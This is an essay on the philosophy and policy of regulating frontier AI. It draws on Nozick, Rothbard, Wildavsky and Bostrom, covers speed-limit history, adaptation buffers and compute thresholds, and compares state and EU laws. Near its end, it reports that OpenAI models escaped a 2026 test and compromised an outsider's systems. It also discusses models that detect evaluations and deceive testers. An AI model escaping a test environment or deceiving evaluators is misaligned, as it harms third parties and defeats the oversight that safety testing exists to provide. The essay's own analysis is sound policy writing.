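Suppose the gain is $10 million, the costs are $40 million, and the chance of getting caught is one in ten. The expected cost is $4 million and the expected gain is $9 million, so the act is still worth trying. To deter it, the law has to add a penalty on top of the compensation, which amounts to forbidding the act.

Nozick's other reasons hold even if the culprit is certain to be caught. Money cannot make up for some injuries, and the culprit may be unable to pay for the rest. Some acts also frighten everyone who might be a victim, including people who are never harmed and so would get no compensation.

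He does not conclude that the law should forbid every crossing without consent. People cause accidents despite good intentions, and they often cannot ask permission because they don't know who the victim will be. That leaves the law three ways to treat a risky act: forbid it and punish it even if nobody gets hurt, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

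Nozick cannot find a principled way to decide how much risk is too much. The obvious method is to forbid acts whose expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, exceeds some limit. But people who believe in natural rights have no natural place to set that limit above zero, because they hold that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. He also notes that a mine or a railway may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. Society permits trains because they are valuable, and somebody has to judge that value.

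Nozick then asks what people are owed when the law restrains them. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, yet a ban on his driving would seriously disadvantage him in a society that depends on cars. Nozick thinks that those who gain safety from such a ban must compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis. He thinks they owe nothing to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on a neighbour, or to a manufacturer who may not use an efficient but dangerous process near their homes, because the manufacturer can still earn a living by safer methods, as everyone else does.

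A company forbidden to do one dangerous kind of training seems to be in the manufacturer's position. But if a law barred one group of people from AI tools that nearly everybody else used at work, that group would be much like the epileptic driver. Nozick admits that a lot depends on how one describes the act. Playing Russian roulette can be described as having fun, which everyone is allowed to do. A developer could similarly describe training a dangerous model as writing software.

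### Rothbard and the fear of risk

The economist Murray Rothbard, a free-market anarchist, would let the law forbid far less. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982) he argues that an act should be illegal only if it physically invades someone's body or rightful property. He considers "harm" much too vague a test, because Bob greatly harms Jim by winning the woman Jim was about to marry, and the maker of a better razor blade harms a rival who sells a worse one. He accepts force in self-defence against an imminent threat, but not against vague future threats or simple possession of a weapon.

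The Stanford philosopher Jared Warren defends a version of this view in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026). He quotes Rothbard's 1977 warning that if people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit." Warren distinguishes aggressive acts from acts that merely make aggression more likely. A robber who tries to enter a house has begun an attack, but known robbers who meet for pizza have not, even if robberies tend to follow. Warren especially objects that Nozick allows coercion where people lack information about a risk.

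This last objection is serious for AI regulation, because much of that regulation responds to abilities nobody has measured well. If a legislature may restrict whatever it does not understand, it can restrict nearly anything new.

But waiting until a threat is imminent also has a drawback. When someone is about to release a pathogen, the developer whose model helped them may have finished its part months earlier. Warren concedes that the idea of an aggressive act would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. Training a model with unknown abilities is much more like an experiment than like an aggressive act such as burglary.

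Warren also discusses a Professor Evil, who designs a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Natural-rights theorists disagree about whether such catastrophes justify an exception, and Nozick mostly avoided the issue. Warren thinks it would be permissible to kill a mad scientist to save the world. So even a view close to Rothbard's can allow people to stop a catastrophe, provided that it is imminent and an identifiable person would cause it. Most AI developers would not fit that description, including those whose critics think them reckless.

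### Private nuclear weapons

It is hard to argue seriously that private individuals should be free to buy as many nuclear weapons as they want. Winter and Bullock (2026) use this example in *Radical Optionality* against the idea that the market can handle AI unaided. They have considerable sympathy for libertarian complaints about nuclear power. They think regulation made it too expensive to compete, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. But they argue that one can believe all this and still want a law restricting nuclear weapons.

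Someone who merely keeps a warhead has not yet hurt anybody, so a ban on private warheads forbids an act only because of its risk. Hayek could treat the ban like a ban on poison. Nozick could add that no private owner could compensate a city for destroying it, and that the ban would leave the owner free to live as other people do.

Rothbard's test gives a stranger result. Simply possessing a weapon is not an assault, so the test seems to allow someone to keep a nuclear weapon. A follower of his could reply that a nuclear weapon, unlike a rifle, can't be used against an attacker without killing bystanders, so merely keeping one threatens the whole town. This reply is sensible, but it gives up the requirement that a threat be imminent. Anyone who gives that up has to judge, as Nozick does, how much risk is too much.

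The example shows that a general rule may forbid people to have something before it injures anyone, but not that any AI system is enough like a warhead to be treated the same way. A warhead has almost no peaceful uses, whereas a model that could help make a pathogen might also help make the vaccine. Winter and Bullock say that AI on the scale of the industrial revolution is still only a possibility, and that detailed rules for nuclear weapons would probably have been foolish before anyone was developing them. They want governments to build the ability to regulate and to avoid overregulating in the meantime.

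Another complication is that bans on private nuclear weapons leave governments free to own them. If a law took dangerous models away from companies but let the state keep its own, the danger would remain and the state would gain power. Legislators would have to defend the state's exemption separately.

### Speed limits in Britain

Speed limits are a more ordinary case of forbidding a risk. The economist John Quiggin describes Britain's early experience with them in *The red flag (not that one)* (2026). In 1896 Parliament replaced its old restrictions on road vehicles with a limit of 14 mph, which it soon raised to 20. Motorists largely ignored the limit, and in 1931 Britain abolished speed limits for cars.

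In 1934, cars killed more than 7,000 people. About 70 per cent of them were pedestrians and cyclists, and barely one household in ten owned a car. In 1935 the government introduced a limit of 30 mph in built-up areas and this time enforced it, with unmarked police cars and more than 75,000 fines in the first calendar year. According to Quiggin's figures, road deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year, which would be over 700 lives.

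The figures do not show that abolishing the limit caused the deaths. Quiggin gives no total for the years just before 1931, when drivers were breaking the limit anyway. Britain also made new drivers take a test from 1935, so the 30 mph limit cannot be credited with all of the improvement. Still, the timing fits what one would expect from slowing cars near pedestrians.

Most of the acts that the British speed limit forbade would have been harmless, since a driver who went through a town at 45 mph would nearly always have hit no one. Nozick describes this sort of problem, in which the risk from each act is too small to worry about but the total risk is alarming. He notes that banning every such act may be stricter than necessary. The British limit was narrower than a total ban because it applied only where there were many bystanders.

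Nozick also discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, because each gains the same freedom. This fits a country where almost everyone drives, but in Britain in 1934 most households faced the risk from cars without being able to impose it on anyone else. The risks of frontier AI are even more one-sided, because only a few companies train the models, although many people benefit from using them.

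In the Reason article, Postrel lists traffic laws among specific rules, along with company policies and university honor codes. Traffic laws are an odd fit, because a pedestrian cannot choose another speed limit for the street outside her house. The limit is acceptable because of the danger to her, and letting drivers choose among competing speed limits would not remove that danger.

The investor Marc Andreessen prefers to compare resistance to AI with an earlier British law, which required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of each vehicle. That law also concerned danger to other people. Parliament wrote it for steam traction engines, which might frighten horses, and dropped the flag requirement in 1878 after that worry had faded. But the law prescribed a clumsy method and held every vehicle to walking pace. The 30 mph limit let motorists choose their own cars, routes and destinations.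 It also did not restrict how fast manufacturers improved their cars, whereas the "speed limit" that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants would restrict the pace of AI development. A rule can therefore address a real danger and still be a bad rule, so Hayek's question about costs still applies.

### Imposed dangers and disliked results

This suggests that we should ask whether each proposed limit on AI forbids people from endangering others without their consent or forbids a result that its drafters dislike.

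Phrasing a rule as "no one may" does not settle whether it is an acceptable general rule. Rothbard points out that one can phrase any command as a prohibition, so a duty to pay a tax can become a ban on refusing to pay it. Similarly, a duty to follow the government's plan for AI can become a ban on training models outside the plan.

A law might forbid publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Supporters would say the law protects strangers from an epidemic, while opponents would say it keeps the best models in the hands of a few companies that charge for access. Both could be right, so one has to look at how the law is written.

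The best single sign of a rule's purpose is probably whether people can escape the rule by removing the danger. Suppose one bill forbids anyone to publish the weights of a model that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon. A developer who removes that ability, and shows that it cannot easily be restored, may publish. Another bill forbids anyone to publish the weights of any advanced model unless a minister agrees, and the minister may refuse in order to protect the national AI industry. Under this bill, a developer could remove every danger and still be refused.

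A bill's exemptions matter too. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek describes formal rules as useful to people lawmakers cannot identify, for purposes they cannot foresee. If the sponsors of a bill on model weights could name the companies that would profit from it, and those companies were exempt, the bill would look like industrial policy. Identifiable winners alone would not prove that it was, because a ban on one poison always helps whoever sells the substitute.

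*Imposed Risk Controversies*, a 1982 article in the Cato Journal, distinguishes risks imposed on people from risks they have accepted. An adult who knowingly relies on an experimental AI tutor has accepted the chance of some bad lessons, but the victims of an engineered virus have not accepted any risk. So a rule that only protects informed adults from their own choices does not forbid an imposed danger, even if the danger is real.

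If lack of consent were enough to justify a ban, legislators could forbid almost any change they disliked. This is a problem for those who would say that AI companies, too, are imposing a new kind of society on everyone without consent. A translator who loses her job to an AI system is worse off, and she may deserve help, but she is in the position of the man with the inferior blade in Rothbard's razor blade example, which is useful whatever one thinks of the rest of his theory. A law that banned AI translation to save her job would direct an outcome, whereas a law against releasing a system that could disable a hospital's equipment would protect people's bodies and property, as laws against violence and trespass do.

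The question leaves open how probable a danger must be before the law may forbid it. Nozick found no principled answer, and there may not be one, though many people would forbid unrecoverable harm at a lower probability. Legislators should at least be able to explain who might get hurt and how. If they cannot, it is hard to see what danger they are forbidding.

The private motives of a rule's supporters matter less. Some supporters of the 30 mph limit may simply have resented motorists, but motorists could still drive wherever they liked if they kept to it.

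## Whether society can learn from the harm by trial and error

Dynamists tolerate mistakes because they expect people to notice and correct them. So even where legislators are entitled to forbid a risk, they have a good reason to wait if people could learn from the harm without great loss. To learn from harm, a society has to survive it, notice it, trace its cause and find a remedy that works, preferably before it happens again.

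### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky spent much of his career defending learning by trial and error. In April 1979, days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas, he wrote to the magazine American Scientist to deny that the accident had proved him wrong. His letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), contrasts anticipation, which means preventing harm, with resilience, which is the capacity to overcome difficulties after harm occurs.

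Wildavsky's main objection to anticipation is that the harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. Guarding against all of them costs so much that small organisations cannot compete. The large ones that remain tend to respond to a surprise in the same way, and that response is likely to be wrong and late. Heavy spending on prevention can therefore make disasters rarer but worse. It also reduces the number of trials, so more errors go uncorrected. He thought the steam engine would never have survived a demand for trials without error.

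He did not want to rely on resilience alone, though. In the same letter he suggested guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they come. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can cope when one fails. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. But they also warned that it could use up its resources guarding against disasters that never happen.

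Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) contains the fullest version of the theory. According to a review by the sociologist James Short, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it, which is a demanding standard. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, explains that anticipation works only if people know what the harm would be, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse.

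Taken by itself, this rule is a bad guide to a poorly understood danger that could kill everyone, because it favors resilience, which requires survivors. Another part of Wildavsky's theory, the "rule of sacrifice", avoids this problem. It holds that the whole stays stable because its parts take risks. One company can go bankrupt, for example, and the rest of the industry can learn from it. Wildavsky also wanted people to sample the unknown in small doses. The rule of sacrifice doesn't support a trial that puts the whole at risk.

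Short also doubts that experience deserves so much of the credit for safety. Scientists discovered many hazards through research and careful monitoring, and he thinks public health improved partly because governments were more active in anticipating harm than Wildavsky would have liked. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) write in *The Rise of Resilience* that Wildavsky's book won much praise but inspired little empirical work.

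### The argument from ruin

Suppose that each trial of some technology carries a 1% chance of unrecoverable harm, and that the trials are independent. The chance of surviving 100 trials is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. After 500 trials it is less than 1%. Nothing that the survivors learn can lower the risk they have already run, and the one accident that would have taught them most is the one that leaves nobody to learn from it.

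Suppose that another technology causes a recoverable accident in 10% of trials, and that engineers halve the rate after each accident. On average, the first accident comes after 10 trials, the second 20 trials later, and the third 40 trials later still. After the third accident, about 70 trials in, engineers reduce the rate to 1.25%. Without learning, those 70 trials would have caused about seven accidents instead of three. This technology starts out ten times as likely to go wrong as the first, but society can keep using it because it can recover from each accident.

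A clean record is also only limited evidence of safety. If each trial carried a 3% risk of disaster, there would still be almost a 5% chance of getting through 100 trials without one.

The 37% figure depends on the risk staying the same in every trial. If developers could cut the risk by a tenth after each trial, by studying tests and minor failures, the chance of surviving 100 trials would be about 90%, and later trials would add very little danger. The argument from ruin is therefore strongest when people can learn nothing about the big failure from small ones.

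It also matters what the 1% means. In early 2025, astronomers thought the asteroid YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already set, and the 2% reflected uncertainty that better measurements could resolve. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended, as the same kind of uncertainty. Nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and research might tell us.

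If the 1% expresses that kind of doubt, repeated trials do not add to the risk. If a technology has a 99% chance of being harmless and a 1% chance of destroying everyone the first time anyone uses it, the chance of surviving 100 trials is still 99%, because surviving the first shows that the technology is harmless. This is much less reassuring for frontier AI, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not, so a hundred safe models do not prove that the next one is safe.

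Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that anyone can justify a figure such as 1%. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record or rules to work from. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If the risk per trial is one in 10,000 rather than 1%, the chance of surviving 100 trials is about 99%. So the argument from ruin explains why a small repeated risk can be unacceptable, but a legislator still needs some reason to think that a particular kind of AI poses such a risk.

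### Black balls and grey balls

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is the best-known version of the worry about ruin. Toner listed it among her examples of a preference for control. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, and that people cannot put a ball back.

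To show what a black ball might be like, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A real one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. The government could try to keep the easy method secret by closing university physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. After a few cities had been destroyed, the government might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing them.

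Everyone in this story learns very quickly what destroyed the cities and why. But they have no tolerable remedy, so the lesson does them little good.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out illegal acts, no world authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Leaving this condition would require far more preventive policing, stronger global governance, or both. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

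Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Most people would survive either of these, and they could try to prevent a second disaster. A technology could therefore be a black ball by his definition without causing unrecoverable harm.

Toner gives three answers when people ask her for an alternative to central control. She thinks we are probably doomed if black balls are real. She complains that people in AI safety fixate on solutions to black balls and seem not to care how bad those solutions would be if there are none. She also thinks many balls are probably medium or dark grey, with a risk that depends on how society is organised, so presuming they are black would be a mistake.

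The first answer is too quick, since even a small chance of surviving a black ball might be worth a lot. The third is more useful to a legislator. An AI model that can generate instructions for making a dangerous virus is a much greater threat if companies will post synthetic DNA to anyone who orders it. Bostrom would partly agree. For biological risks, he suggests background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else. But he regards such measures as partial protection against a limited set of black balls, and nobody can be sure whether a technology is a black ball before inventing it.

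### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for harm instead of trying to keep powerful AI in few hands, a policy they call nonproliferation. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost of building them keeps falling, so they expect enforcement to become steadily more draconian. They think the policy is brittle because a single theft of a model's weights could defeat it. Concentration is also dangerous because many applications built on one AI model would share its flaws. Similarly, a worm written for Microsoft Windows in the 2000s could spread almost anywhere because so many people used Windows.

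They would put the defences closer to where the damage would happen. A terrorist who gets good advice from a chatbot still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master skills that are hard to learn from text. Sellers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders and governments can track dangerous materials, and both measures work just as well against a terrorist who has never used AI.

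Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of computer security in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage. People responded by paying for reports of flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and installing patches faster, without having to restrict access to computers. Programmers also built automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

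The same essay admits that the change was painful. Attackers had a large advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today, and the US government has done little about it. Resilience needs money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by decree. Someone who opposes limits on AI because society can adapt should therefore be able to say who is paying for that adaptation.

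Resilience will appeal to dynamists because it relies on many people protecting what they know best, though it may not suit every danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of their proposals, such as early warning systems and legal protection for researchers, would help whatever AI becomes. But they concede that others, including openly released models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course, which works only if the evidence for doing so arrives in time. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* also counts superintelligent AI among the threats less well suited to resilience.

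Society can combine resilience with limits on AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), for example, calls adaptation a crucial complement to measures that modify what AI systems can do.

### Adaptation buffers

One way to combine them is to use a short delay to prepare. The first company to reach a given level of AI ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching it then falls rapidly. Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the same ability often runs on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

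Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability an "adaptation buffer." During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do. They could prepare for cyberattacks by training the operators of power and water systems and using the best available models to build new defensive tools, and for pandemics by stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these examples as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

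Governments and companies can lengthen a buffer by delaying the spread of an ability or by predicting it earlier. This is one reason Toner wants friction before open release. She also supports trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. When she wrote, OpenAI had already reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, so she concluded that the buffer for that ability had begun.

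Society may have less time to adapt than Toner hoped. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A hospital would struggle to replace its computer systems in that time, and building a vaccine factory takes even longer. Toner is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive together within a few years. She is also much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long dealt with criminals who gain better tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

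### When Thierer accepts precaution

Adam Thierer uses "permissionless innovation," the title of one of his books, to mean letting people try new technologies by default. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he quotes Postrel's description of mistakes as "the correctable by-products of experimentation." But he accepts that not all mistakes are correctable, and he would reserve the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb."

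Thierer thinks autonomous weapons already meet this test and some police uses of algorithmic profiling may. He also accepts limits on nuclear and chemical technologies, even outside the military. But he thinks most AI is nothing like a hand grenade. He expects its failures to be mundane and hard to foresee, so a regulator who tries to prevent them in advance will probably guard against the wrong ones.

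Thierer's test depends on how the "or" in his list of features is read. If one feature is enough, an irreversible catastrophe meets the test even when it is unlikely. If the harm must also be highly probable and immediate, the technology with a 1% risk of ruin per trial would never meet it, although it would probably destroy its users within 70 trials. The first reading better fits Thierer's concern with learning, because people can't learn from an irreversible catastrophe, even an improbable one.

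He also wants critics of a technology to prove the danger with a proper cost-benefit analysis. That is fair for most products. But critics cannot give an example of an unrecoverable harm until it is too late, so legislators have to decide how far to trust laboratory tests, theory and smaller accidents.

### Warnings from 2026

Some recent warnings about AI have come from computer security. In the best case, defenders find a flaw before attackers do, the software's developers release a fix, and each website decides whether to shut down until it has installed it. This is close to what Wildavsky and Postrel would hope for.

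The test that OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 went less well, because the models compromised an outsider's systems during an exercise meant to measure danger safely. But OpenAI reported the incident, so other companies could check their own test environments. Whether a company should pay damages for such a near miss is a question for liability law.

A company can sometimes learn of a danger before any accident. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and through Project Glasswing it gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair their systems. This early access is an example of an adaptation buffer. Kapoor and Narayanan call the project important but insufficient, because it does not reach most of the schools, hospitals and small agencies that need help.

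Both cases concern computer security, where learning from failure is unusually easy. Programmers can write one fix and copy it to millions of machines, and a company can often restore a damaged server from a backup. An engineered virus could spread for weeks before doctors recognised it, and nobody could bring back the people it killed. A quick response to a software flaw is therefore poor evidence that people would respond quickly enough to an epidemic.

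The known incidents are also only those that somebody noticed, which matters most for AI systems that might deceive the people testing them. If a model behaved well only because it detected a test, its developers would miss the minor failures that should have warned them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings. They may be right, but a legislator who relies on their answer should still want to know how often such examinations catch a deceptive model, because a model that successfully deceived its testers would pass a long run of tests just as an honest one would.

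## Drawing the line by compute, capability or company

A threshold determines only whom a law covers, so it is worth judging separately from the duty it triggers. California uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine who must publish safety information, but a legislature could use the same threshold for a licensing requirement or a ban.

A badly drawn threshold catches harmless developers or misses dangerous ones. Catching harmless developers is a minor problem if they only have to post a document on a website, but a serious one if they must wait for an official's permission. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI promised to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that nobody can tell whether the proposal would protect newcomers or entrench the established companies, because OpenAI did not define the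 threshold or say who would pay for compliance.

### The lines in force and proposed

The figure of 10^26 entered American policy through an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later rescinded. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the number arbitrary. California's legislators used it again in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that most of the bill's supporters saw the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, and that no research had shown that models become especially dangerous at that point. Critics complained that smaller developers would cross the line as computing got cheaper, so a later amendment limited the bill to models whose computing also cost at least $100 million.

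California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It kept the 10^26 threshold and added a test of company size based on revenue, as the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows. Illinois copied both thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York has them too. The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer by spending on compute, but legislators replaced that with California's revenue test before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

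The European Union's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold, above which it treats a model as posing "systemic risk." CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Act also lets authorities designate smaller models directly. Anthropic (2026) has proposed using the Act's compute threshold in a US federal law, combined with a test of company size.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Company size | Status |
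|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million brings extra duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Enacted in 2026 |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Proposed June 2026 |

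The state laws and Anthropic's proposal use company size differently. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^27 operations, earns $400 million and spends $900 million on research. In California it would have the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer. Under Anthropic's proposal it would have no duties, because a developer has to meet both the compute test and the company-size test.

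### Counting a training run

Developers can estimate their training compute before they start. A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 3.8 × 10^25 training operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones.

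Outsiders often lack these figures because most companies keep them secret. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had identified 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out. When a company publishes too little, Epoch estimates the compute from the model's test scores. For models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch thought the compute for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so it could not tell whether the model was above California's threshold.

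A regulator could demand the company's records, but someone still has to decide which computing to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some hard cases. Companies use AI to write artificial training text, and the computing that produces it may or may not count. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so some of the work happens twice. A company might also use a model covered by the law to discover a much more efficient design, then use that design to train a powerful successor below the line.

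SB 53 settles some of these questions. It counts fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). It also seems to exclude a hospital that downloads a huge model and makes small changes to it, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. But the definition does not mention artificial training text. A company near the threshold would prefer whichever answer kept it below the threshold, and each state could answer differently.

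### How quickly the number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take 2.5 × 10^25 a year later. After two years it would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold of 10^25.

In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was roughly fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Other estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold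 and fiftyfold. MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from AI, gives one of the highest estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10^26 model takes two years later | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold (halving every 8.4 months) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 28 months |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | 6 × 10^24 | 20 months |
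| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 3 × 10^22 | 7 months |

No single row is very reliable. Epoch AI's newsletter calls the evidence shoddy. Researchers often have to guess how much compute a model used, and companies may tune their models to the benchmarks researchers use to compare them. The gains may also arrive unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured improvement (on a logarithmic scale) to one design change, the switch to the "Transformer" that modern language models use. It also finds much smaller efficiency gains for small models. A legislature that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage every year could therefore be wrong in most years. Still, even on the slowest estimate in the table, a tenfold gap closes in under two and a half years, which is a short time for a statute.

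The largest training runs have meanwhile grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. To keep a compute threshold level with them, a regulator would have to multiply it by five each year, so 10^26 would become 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. Keeping it level with a fixed ability would instead mean dividing it by four each year, on Amodei's guess, which would bring it to about 6 × 10^24 over the same period. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 400.

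A legislature therefore has to decide what the threshold is for. Ball argues for watching the frontier because new abilities usually appear there first, so the state can see what many more people will soon have. That is a reason to raise the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to lower it as dangerous models get cheaper to train, and that compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train one. California chose to focus on the frontier. Under SB 53, a state department recommends updates to keep the definition there, although the legislature also found that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

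If a compute threshold stays fixed, more and more models will cross it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 models above that line by the end of 2028, and 165 above the European threshold. The real count may be growing more slowly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put it at a handful of models above 10^26 in 2026, though it is hard to be sure because so many companies keep their compute figures secret.

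A relative threshold would avoid this, such as one covering any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In Epoch AI's median projection, only about 11 notable models would meet it in 2030. But a rival's secret training run could then change whether the law covers a company, which makes it hard to plan. Last year's models would also drop out of the law while remaining as dangerous as before.

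### The lightest touch, or a passing technology frozen into law

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued for compute thresholds in 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. He considers most AI regulation ill-conceived, or premature because the technology is still changing. But he wants the government to watch the few companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. He argues that a compute threshold is the lightest and best-targeted way to identify them. It is an imperfect measure of ability but a very simple one. He doesn't think the rule would keep competitors out, because a company that can afford a $100 million training run can also afford to test the result and disclose what it finds.

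CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes a similar point about competition, and adds that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify.

Hammond also thinks the alternatives, laws based on "use" or "risk", often cover far more people, though they may sound friendlier to markets. A Texas bill from 2025, HB 1709, supports him, since it was more burdensome than a rule for five or ten AI companies would be. It required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services, and it defined "decision" very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have had to write both before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

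Dickinson and Frazier take the opposite view, that compute thresholds write one brief stage of a technology into law. They use SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as examples. Legislators wanted to cover only the biggest models, but many others will cross the same threshold, so the law will end up governing ordinary models. By then, companies will have built their compliance departments around it, and some people will have an interest in keeping it. If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier would like statutes to expire unless someone shows that they work.

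The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Hammond recommends compute thresholds as a temporary measure, and he was defending one in an executive order, which a president can cancel in a day. A threshold in a statute is harder to remove. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

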